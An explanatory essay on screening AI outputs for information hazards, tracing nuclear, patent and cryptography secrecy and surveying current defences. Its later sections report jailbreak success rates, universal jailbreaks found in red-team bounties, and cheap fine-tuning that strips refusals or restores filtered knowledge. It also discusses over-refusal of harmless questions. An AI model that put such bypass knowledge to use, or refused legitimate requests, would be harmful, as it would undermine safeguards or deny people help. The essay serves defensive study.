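# Screening AI Outputs for Information Hazards Before Release: Who Would Have to Be Trusted, and Why It Is Difficult

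## What is an information hazard, and where can an AI output be screened?

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Publishing the design of a nuclear weapon creates one, and so, on a much smaller scale, does telling someone the score of a football match they plan to watch later. Information hazards have become a practical concern for AI because AI systems write answers for hundreds of millions of people and have begun to produce new scientific results, and some of those outputs could help a person do serious harm. Screening means examining an output before release and deciding whether to release, alter, delay, restrict or withhold it. The screener is the person, body (such as a review board) or program that decides.

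The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could do harm or help someone do it. Biosecurity researchers and others still use this definition. The word "true" separates information hazards from misinformation. Correcting a chatbot's error about a patient's medicine dose removes the danger, whereas correcting a flawed set of weapon instructions increases it. A screener therefore can't use accuracy as a test of safety. Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not try to work out how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so the definition alone does not justify withholding information.

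People often read the term "information hazard" too narrowly or too widely, and the research group Convergence Analysis wrote a post to clarify it. The cases worth worrying about mostly hurt people other than the one who learns the fact, though some readers think an information hazard must hurt the learner, as a spoiler does. A hazard is a risk, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can count as one even if the technology later proves safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the group suggests saying "potential information hazard", and it advises against applying the label to the whole of biology.

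That last warning concerns dual-use knowledge, which can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2025) notes that most information could conceivably serve either purpose, so it defines a narrower class, the "information hazard of concern". This is information that someone could misapply with little or no modification and with broad consequences for health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The wording comes from a May 2024 US government policy. The government replaced that policy in July 2026 with one that relies less on lists of named pathogens and more on judgements of risk, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

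The RAND paper also gives an example of how ordinary dual-use material can look. In 2001, al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical books and journals. The programme never led to the attack he wanted. Doctors and immunologists read those same journals for their normal work, and a screener looking at any one of the articles would have seen only medical content.

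### How dangerous information travels

Bostrom sorts information hazards by their effects (an enemy grows stronger, a market stops working, a reader suffers distress) and by six "modes", the forms in which the information travels. The modes matter more for screening, because a screener can examine the output but can only guess at its effects.

The atomic bomb illustrates two modes. A blueprint for a bomb is a data hazard because its specific details are dangerous. The idea alone that a fission reaction could make a bomb is an idea hazard. It contains no details, but it may be all a well-prepared developer needs. A successful test also shows rivals that such a bomb can be built.

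An attention hazard is a risk created by pointing to a fact or field as important, even when its content is already known. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm must search through countless methods, most of which work badly, so anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens the search. For instance, an attacker can infer from a public debate focused on defence against viral attacks that viruses are a promising weapon.

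The other three modes are less familiar. A template hazard comes from an example that people copy, such as a bad role model. A signalling hazard comes from what communicating reveals about the sender. For example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots because working on it would make them look like crackpots. An evocation hazard comes from how something is told. A vivid account of an event can set off a reaction that a dry account would not.

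A filter that only processes text works best on data hazards, because the dangerous information is on the page and a program can compare it with known examples. It can catch some evocation hazards, since tone is a property of the words, but the same passage can upset one reader and not another. Idea hazards are harder to catch because an idea can fit into one sentence of everyday words, and how dangerous it is depends on what the reader can already do.

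A filter mostly fails against attention hazards, because every sentence in an answer may be public and harmless on its own while the harm lies in the selection. Template and signalling hazards can lie outside the text. In late November 2026, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic posted a link to the website of a new panel of cryptographers, with no finding attached. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the link prompted speculation about a breakthrough. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* describes fears that AI had broken the encryption protecting banks and messaging apps. Once the papers were out, NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) made clear that it had not. The case is at the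 edge of Bostrom's definition, because people drew a false conclusion from a true signal. Still, a filter checking the post for dangerous content would have missed the hazard, because it would have found only a web address.

Screening can itself reveal information. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it will infer that the concealed idea is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the Thatcher government tried to ban it. Similarly, an AI assistant that answers nine questions in a series and refuses the tenth shows the user which question mattered.

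### Five points at which screening can happen

A developer can begin before the model exists, by filtering the training data. This limits what the model can output later, though it doesn't screen the outputs themselves. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed how this works for biology. A program first checked each document against a list of keywords. Documents containing at least two of them could then go to a classifier, a program that here sorted text into dangerous and harmless, and the team removed what it flagged. Models trained on the remaining text did poorly on questions used as a proxy for bioweapons knowledge and showed no loss of general ability. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material.

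Filtering the training data has two big weaknesses. The filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, which many assistants now have. Further training can also restore the removed knowledge at little cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work on protein sequences instead of prose. The models got worse at viral proteins, as intended, but further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of about 80 dollars of computing for the largest model. The same team estimates that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars. Both figures assume that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to train a model, which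 is a real obstacle for a novice but a minor one for a competent laboratory.

Dual-use material adds another difficulty. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that developers in these cases care about what users can get out of the model, but filtering training data changes what the model knows. Removing the knowledge also takes it away from vaccine researchers.

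Once the model is running, the developer can screen the request, the response or both. The developer can check the request before the model writes anything. Checking the response means examining what the person would receive, which may be more or less alarming than the request. Developers can also train the model to refuse, so that it does the screening as well as writing the response.

All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a company that keeps its model's parameters on its own servers can monitor and filter the model's inputs and outputs. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the user can delete the filter. Maiwald and colleagues also cite work in which a few hundred steps of further training undid a model's refusals. For open-weight models, then, the developer can control only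 the training data and whether to publish the parameters at all.

A developer can also screen users instead of text. Under trusted access, it gives vetted users what it withholds from everyone else. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted organisations. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a possible version with a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. Trusted access suits dual-use knowledge better than any text filter can, since the same paragraph may be appropriate for a hospital but not for a stranger. However, trusted users may pass on what they receive. One expert whom the RAND team consulted remarked that controlling information is very difficult once the government has it, even when officials share it only on a "need-to-know" basis.

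The last point for screening is the publication of a finding. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on dual-use research, did much of the early thinking about this in a June 2007 framework. An excerpt from it, *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, includes a chart of the stages at which research gets out. Publication comes near the end, after funding applications, seminars, conference posters, talks with collaborators and peer review. If a screener waits for the finished manuscript, a few dozen people may already know the finding.

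### Answers and discoveries

These points of screening serve two quite different settings.

One place to screen an AI's output is in its answers to users. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If human readers spent one minute on each, ChatGPT alone would need about five million of them working eight-hour days. So programs do most of the screening, and they have to decide almost at once. Most answers restate things that are already in books or on the web. When such an answer is dangerous, it is usually because it gathers facts, explains them or points the user to them, and seldom because any one fact is new.

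The other setting is discoveries, new results that a developer or research group could publish or withhold. There are few of them, so people can read each one and take weeks over it. Anthropic's release of November 2026, for example, consisted of four papers, and outside cryptographers and the US government saw drafts beforehand. But reviewers have nothing to compare a discovery with. An early question in NSABB's list for assessing research is whether the information is novel. A discovery is novel by definition, so reviewers can't reassure themselves that the information is already on the web.

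Withholding also has a different effect in each case. A user who gets no answer can try a library, a search engine or another company's model, but a discovery that its finder withholds is unavailable to everyone else, at least until another person or system makes it.

The two sometimes overlap. A mathematician or chemist working with an assistant may get a new result during an ordinary conversation, and that result is then screened as an answer would be, by a program in a fraction of a second, with no outside reader. This will presumably happen more often as models get better at research.

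### The decisions, and the two ways to get them wrong

In the NSABB framework, the decision about communication is "not necessarily a binary (yes/no) one". The framework divides the choice into content, timing and distribution, and a screener can combine options from each, which yield the five decisions below. The examples for AI answers are adapted, since the board had scientific research in mind.

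| Decision | For an answer to a user | For a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The user gets the full answer | The finder publishes everything at once |
| Alter | The model explains the principle and leaves out the details | The paper appears without the method or the sensitive data |
| Delay | Hardly ever useful, since the user will look elsewhere | The finder waits for an agreed condition, such as a working defence |
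| Restrict | Only vetted users get the answer | Only readers with a need to know see the paper |
| Withhold | The model refuses | The finder does not publish |

Altering a paper can mean adding to it as well as cutting. NSABB suggests that a paper explain its value for public health and the safety measures behind the work. The board also said that any restriction on scientific communication should be "the rare exception rather than the rule". For the most severe risks, Atanda and colleagues' framework recommends not doing the research, which is an earlier intervention than any in the table.

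A screener can block a harmless output (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). For a screener of given skill, reducing one kind of error increases the other, so somebody has to choose which to tolerate.

O'Brien and colleagues openly chose to remove too much in order to keep false negatives low. In the last phase of training, their keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents. When they sent those documents on to the classifier, the share removed fell to 4.96%. The classifier, which also makes mistakes, classified nearly half of the documents flagged by the keyword list as harmless. Removing too much is acceptable for training data, because the model has plenty of other text to learn from. False positives would do much more harm in screening answers, because each one would mean refusing someone, such as a student or a nurse, who asked a fair question.

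The two errors also differ in how easily they are noticed. A user can see a refusal and complain, but a dangerous answer that gets through may go unnoticed until someone acts on it, and even then nobody may trace the act back to the answer. When the output is a discovery, false positives can go unnoticed too, because outsiders can't object to the withholding of a result they have never heard of.

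## Why has screening dangerous knowledge been a job for governments?

Physicists were the first to screen nuclear research, in 1939 and 1940, when the US government declined to take part. They had the expertise, but they could not force a reluctant laboratory to join them.

### The physicists' own censorship

In December 1938 two German chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, showed that neutrons can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. By March 1939 physicists had evidence that each split releases two or three more neutrons, enough in principle for a chain reaction and a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist then at Columbia University, had begun asking colleagues in America, Britain and France in February to stop publishing on fission, because he feared that Nazi Germany would use their results.

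He was asking a lot of scientists, who get credit for a discovery by publishing it first and rely on other people's criticism to find their mistakes. Under the plan, authors would protect their credit by sending their papers to a journal as usual, which fixed the date of the discovery, and asking the editor not to print them yet. Most American and British physicists in the field were willing, and the editors of the main journals agreed.

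The plan still failed in 1939. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of US nuclear secrecy, attributes the failure to disagreement among the Americans and "communication difficulties", mainly with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work. In the usual account, Joliot answered that he preferred to publish, and his group's neutron measurements appeared in *Nature* that April. On either account, one group outside the agreement was enough to defeat it, because Columbia gained nothing by hiding a number that anyone could read in the French group's paper.

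Szilard and others kept trying. In April 1940 an admiral observing a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, since the government would do nothing. In June the physicist Gregory Breit started a review committee under the National Research Council. Authors sent it their fission papers before publication. The committee passed the sensitive ones to a short list of researchers, and the journals were to print them later under their original dates.

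Probably the most important paper that scientists withheld in this period showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German physicists made similar measurements but got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. This is among the strongest historical cases for withholding research, but it helped only because the Germans had failed to get the correct result themselves.

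The scheme also gave information away. The Princeton physicist L. A. Turner held back a paper that pointed towards plutonium, but shortly afterwards *Physical Review* published a Berkeley paper containing a clue to it, and the British embassy protested. Meanwhile, a Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were publishing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

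In August 2002 the American Society for Microbiology voluntarily began checking papers submitted to its journals for information that terrorists might use. But an editor can only reject a paper, and the author can then take it elsewhere.

### Secret from birth

Official control of fission research began in the summer of 1940, when a new defence research body led by civilian scientists took over the uranium work. Its leaders wanted to convince the military that professors could keep secrets, so they introduced oaths, security clearances and "compartments", in which each person learned only what their task required. The Army tightened these rules after it took charge of the bomb project in 1942.

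After the war, Congress had to decide how to control atomic information in peacetime. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the law, introduced in December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. One witness told the senators that basic knowledge and practical know-how run into one another "in indescribable confusion", and Congress abandoned the distinction. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 controlled nearly all information about atomic energy. An official booklet, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, explains that the controls were this broad because nuclear weapons seemed so unlike other weapons, and so destructive, that slowing their spread called for extraordinary measures.

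The Act created a legal category called Restricted Data. The 1954 version, which replaced the original, defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); or the use of that material to produce energy. Only data that the government has declassified is excluded. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data.

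For most official secrets, an official looks at the information and decides to classify it. Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is legally secret from the moment it exists. Officials can only decide to release it or move it to another category. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* points out the odd result that a private person without a security clearance could work out something that counts as Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

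Congress could impose the born-secret rule partly because so little nuclear research was private. The government owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country, and for many years its own facilities produced most new atomic information. The rule would have suited conventional weapons technology poorly, because that relied mostly on companies that developed ideas privately and then tried to sell them. AI is similar in that private companies do most of the work.

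Even so, the government did use the Act on private parties. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, a leading physicist. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their research on enriching uranium with centrifuges, and they stopped.

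Today's rules are milder than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and may not delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, but it need not give details. The first such decision under a 1998 version of this rule was made in June 2001 and concerned SILEX, a laser process for separating isotopes.

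Officials judging new information must also ask whether knowledgeable people already know it and whether publishing it would benefit the public. They can't classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to do so, and they presume that basic science, including mathematics and biology, is unclassified. However, new information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the department has decided, which leaves a private author in an awkward position.

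*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 as the only US statutes to establish a programme for restricting the spread of information. Congress has never passed a similar law for biology, chemistry or cryptography, so officials have had to use narrower tools for those subjects.

### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every kind of technology, but it applies only when an inventor seeks a patent. The procedure, in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, works like this:

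1. The Commissioner of Patents refers an application if its disclosure "might" harm national security. The Defense Department, the nuclear authorities and other designated agencies can then inspect it. Everyone who reads it signs a dated record.
2. If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure "would" cause harm, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.
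3. The order lasts for at most a year, but the Commissioner must renew it each time the agency finds that the national interest still requires it. The law sets no limit on renewals. In wartime an order lasts until a year after the fighting ends.
4. The inventor can claim compensation for the damage and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the two sides can't agree, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest.
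5. Anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The inventor may also lose the application and any claim against the government.

The law requires inventors to get a licence if they want to file abroad within six months of filing at home. Since a 1999 amendment to the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, a secrecy order also stops the Patent Office from publishing the application.

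The Patent Office had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to its figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. It imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in fiscal 2020, and rescinded 40. The patent attorney Steve Hansen gives a later total of 6,543 in his video *Your patent sucks* (2026), but cites no source.

These orders are still rare. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications. That is much closer to the 2020 count than to the 2024 count of 356, but even 356 is only about one in 1,700 applications. A former Commissioner of Patents said that a few dozen of the office's roughly 10,000 employees handle the work.

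Outsiders can't easily judge whether the agencies choose well. The Federation of American Scientists noted in its review of fiscal 2018 that the government had not released the criteria it uses. The Federation also called "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on private inventors, constitutionally suspect because they restrain the speech of people who don't work for the government. The Patent Office imposed 25 of these orders in fiscal 2023 and none in fiscal 2024.

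The Act's main limit for screening AI outputs is that review begins only when someone applies for a patent. A chatbot's answer never passes through the Patent Office, and neither does a scientific paper whose authors don't want a patent.

### Cryptography and the NSA

Academic cryptographers raised this problem in the 1970s, when they began to publish strong ciphers without asking permission. In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that talks at an upcoming conference might break arms export rules, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, then lifted it within months after an outcry.

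The NSA then turned to persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publication but be free to ignore its advice. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok, who described the NSA as trying to extend the "born secret" concept to cryptography by voluntary agreement rather than legislation.

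Some authors did submit papers to the NSA, and by most accounts the agency seldom asked for changes. When it did object, it couldn't force anyone to comply, just as Szilard couldn't force Joliot. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper on ciphers by one of the company's researchers, Ralph Merkle. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

### The Progressive case

The US government's most serious attempt to stop a private publication came in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer, had used public material and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. He wrote it up for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". He and his editor wanted to show that official secrecy was ineffective and kept citizens out of an important debate.

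The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and considered a longer-lasting one later that month.

Much of the argument was about whether the information was already public. The magazine's lawyers said that any diligent person could find it, and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government conceded that some of it was public. But it said that nobody had published the core of the article before, and that the danger lay in explaining concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This is the compilation problem, in which harmless pieces of information can be dangerous when combined. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, gave sworn evidence for the government that the public literature did not reveal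 the design concepts in Morland's manuscript.

Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with Bethe. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he gave weight to Morland's skill in asking the right questions and recognising which facts mattered. He cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a magazine photograph. Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding dead ends, though he accepted that nobody would build one in a basement with its help. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American test, which counted against the claim that the secret was easy to find.

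Warren still had to deal with the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press, under which American courts start from a heavy presumption against prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed a narrow exception for information such as wartime troop movements. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the bomb article was closer to troop movements. He said the Pentagon Papers were history and the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, whereas in the bomb case it had a specific statute and had shown a risk of grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

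The deciding factor for Warren was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, the error could be corrected later, but wrongly allowing publication might lead to a nuclear war that nobody could undo. But Warren never estimated how likely that war was. Without a probability, the same reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything with a catastrophic worst case, and a cautious screener of AI outputs could easily make the same mistake.

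Warren offered the two sides a panel of mediators, but mediation did not settle the dispute. His injunction forbade publication of any part of the magazine's article that the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data, according to the encyclopedia article *U.S. v. The Progressive*. As far as Warren knew, it was the first prior restraint of its kind in American history.

The injunction lasted about six months. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes how it failed. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter, and several others threatened to. When the magazine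 asked Warren to lift the injunction, he responded with a classified opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read.

Once the information was public, the government dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), so no higher court ever ruled on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

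The lawsuit had also revealed that Morland had got something right. The Code of Federal Regulations bars people with access to Restricted Data from commenting on suspected secrets in the open literature, because a comment can confirm where the secret is and whether it is accurate. It is hard to see how the government could have sued without giving this kind of confirmation.

### Are an AI's answers born secret too?

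The Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Atomic Energy Act already applies to AI. Restricted Data is secret however someone arrives at it, so a model's answer can qualify even if the model assembled it from public sources, as Morland did. If a model gives instructions for a nuclear bomb, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data. The government could then subpoena the outputs, seek an injunction or prosecute.

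The Act requires intent to injure the United States, or at least "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure it or to give a foreign nation an advantage. On Zhang and Henderson's reading, Warren inferred this state of mind from the danger of the material. By that reasoning, a developer that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from advanced models would find it hard to plead ignorance. If they are right, companies that test for such dangers and publish what they find would, unfortunately, be the most exposed under the law.

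They also suggest that what counts as Restricted Data might depend on how a model is released. If the developer can reliably stop the model from giving out the information, perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data. With an open-weight model, users might be able to extract the information from the parameters, so the parameters might be Restricted Data as soon as training encoded the information in them.

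The definition of Restricted Data does seem broad enough to cover all this, but the rest of the argument is weaker. Information that a company generates without a government contract is private, and under the Energy Department's rules only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify it, in writing. One decision could presumably cover a whole subject, as the SILEX decision covered a process, so nobody would have to approve each answer. But it is unclear whether an AI's restatement of an already secret design would need a new decision.

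The precedent is also weak. Zhang and Henderson acknowledge that Warren's ruling is not binding, yet they see a "high chance" of liability for outputs built from public sources. That seems too confident, because the theory relies heavily on one preliminary ruling, and the appeal ended without a decision on the merits.

Prior restraint law adds another obstacle. Warren could read a finished article, compare it with published work and forbid only the technical passages. A court dealing with a chatbot would have to forbid answers that don't exist yet, and an effective order would probably cover many harmless ones. The government would also have to show direct and immediate harm, which is difficult when an answer is useless without scarce material and a large industrial base. The government would have a better case against the release of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall one after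 it is released.

Officials could also prosecute after the fact, or Congress could require developers to install filters, though a judge might see a compulsory filter as a prior restraint on everyone at once. The First Amendment limits the government, not private firms, so an AI company can already withhold, without giving reasons, an answer that the government would have to go to court to suppress.

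All this assumes that an AI's output is protected speech, which US courts have not settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The government could regulate the output much as it regulates other products if it is nobody's speech, but the presumption against prior restraint applies if it is the developer's or the user's. Protection could also rest on the audience's interest in receiving information. Warren wrote that his injunction would infringe "our right to know and to be informed", and readers have that interest whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

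### What governments bring, and how much of it carries over to AI

The most obvious advantage of a government is the power to compel, which both Szilard and the NSA's voluntary scheme lacked. That power works well on an AI company with its staff and servers in the government's own country, but does very little about a developer elsewhere. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the Act by implication treats even foreign nuclear information as Restricted Data, but a foreign laboratory has little reason to comply. Compulsion also fails once enough people have the information, which happened when seven newspapers printed the Argonne letter and happens with an open-weight model on the day of its release.

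Governments also have secret knowledge to compare an output with. Bethe knew the real design, so he could say that Morland's concepts were missing from the public literature. An engineer at an AI company who sees a plausible bomb design can't tell whether it would work, and an official who told the engineer would reveal the secret. So the case for official screening is strong for nuclear weapons, although officials would have to do the checking themselves or give some of the company's staff security clearances.

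Governments have less of an advantage in other fields. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is published in open journals, and university researchers may understand it better than officials do. A new discovery may also be missing from governments' secret files.

Secrecy can make it harder for a government to compare what its scientists know. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that dividing research into compartments had kept American scientists from realising, in the autumn of 1940, that they could produce enough light uranium (the isotope U-235) for bombs. British scientists, who worked without compartments, worked this out and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard hated the Army's rules, so he was not a neutral witness. But a reviewer who sees only one compartment will struggle to notice a dangerous combination of facts from several.

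Vetted staff are the scarcest resource. Clearances make leaks less likely and give the state leverage over anyone who leaks. A few dozen people can screen 600,000 patent applications a year because most need only a glance. Cleared reviewers could screen an AI company's discoveries and help design its filters, but they could not read each of its chatbot's answers. Governments also generally reserve clearances for their own citizens, while AI companies recruit worldwide.

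Compensation deserves more attention than it gets. Breit's committee offered authors their original publication date, which required no money and addressed what they cared about most. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, inventors can claim money, though Hansen notes that they struggle to prove what they would have earned from a product they never sold. Neither remedy fits AI well. A user who gets a refusal has usually lost too little to claim for, even if the total loss across millions of users is large. A company that withholds a mathematical result has no patent application to support a claim, but it could still get credit as authors did in 1940, if a trusted body recorded the date and published the result later.

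The last reason is that governments have a public mandate. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, and *The Progressive* could at least argue its case before a judge. Energy Department officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. An AI company's reviewers work under no comparable public rules, and their employer has a commercial interest in their decisions. But a mandate is worth less when the public can't check how officials use it, a problem that inventors under secrecy orders and the defendants in Wisconsin both faced. Governments can also abuse secrecy for political ends.

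Even a government that uses its mandate well gets that mandate only from its own country's public. Zhang and Henderson think US federal law may already prevent states from regulating what AI models disclose about nuclear weapons, so Californians may be able to influence those rules only through the federal government. Users in Brazil or India have no say at all, although an American company following an American rule would refuse them the same answer.

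## How are AI answers to users screened today?

AI companies screen answers in several layers, because each layer misses some of what another catches. Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot how nerve agents affect the body. The model may refuse. A classifier may block the request before the model answers, or stop the response partway through. If the student's account is flagged often enough, the company may investigate and close it. But the student's university may have an agreement with the company that relaxes some of these checks. Anthropic and OpenAI both screen answers in roughly this way, though the details vary by company and subject.

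### The model's own refusal

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had prepared its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for release by training it to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably. It said it had also added other protections against misuse, along with monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised.

A classifier can only let text through or stop it, whereas a trained model can change its answer, for example by telling a student which enzyme nerve agents block but not how to make the agents.

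Determined users can often get a model to answer anyway by using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on a version of its model Claude that had no classifiers. Claude blocked only 14% of them. The prompts included many of the most effective known attacks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often Claude refuses a plain dangerous request.

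A developer also has to keep the model from refusing too many harmless requests. OpenAI claims, based on its own assessment, that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Both can improve at once if the new model is better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

### Classifiers on the request and the response

Anthropic calls its main filters constitutional classifiers because they are based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many sample requests and responses, which Anthropic translates into other languages and rewrites in the style of known attacks. The company then trains the classifiers on these samples. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules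 and generate new samples without waiting for real cases.

The first version, from early 2025, used one classifier for the request and another for the response. The response classifier runs while the model is still writing, so the user doesn't have to wait for a finished answer. It therefore has to classify an incomplete response, and the user may have read the first half before the classifier flags it.

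*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which evaluates the response together with the request in two stages. First, a probe, a very small program that reads the model's internal calculations as it writes, checks every conversation. This takes almost no extra computing because the model does those calculations anyway. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computing but the user never notices.

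OpenAI's biology filter also has two stages. According to the OpenAI description quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks only whether the content is related to biology. Even a virologist's most routine question would therefore go on to the second stage. Anthropic's probe instead checks for signs of an attempt to get dangerous information.

### How well Anthropic's classifiers did in tests

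| | First generation (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 4.4% of 10,000 generated jailbreaks succeeded, against 86% without classifiers | People found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals | Up by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of all queries |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two rows of attack results come from different tests, so they can't show how much better the successor is. Anthropic also paid people to look for a universal jailbreak in the first-generation system, meaning a single strategy that works on most or all of the dangerous questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an early prototype, 183 people failed to find one, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then let the public attack a version that needed less computation and refused fewer questions, for a week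 in February 2025. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000 in prizes.

The public test was easier than a real attack, partly because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could fix weaknesses as they appeared.

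Attackers found one serious weakness in the successor, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. At the rate seen in the researchers' own tests of the older design, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four serious weaknesses, which is not many more than one. Expert attackers outside the prize programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate two-stage version, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

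An attack that gets past screening may still produce a poor answer. Two attacks that the researchers measured reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of PhD-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Some attacks degrade answers less than others, and the researchers worry that someone will find one that does less damage than these.

Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of "shadow" use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system examined real conversations and recorded what it would have refused. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs directly, their version of the older one refused 0.073% of real queries, so on that comparison the new design cut refusals by about a third. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the new one. The rest of the drop from 0.38%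 presumably came from other changes, such as where the team set the threshold for blocking.

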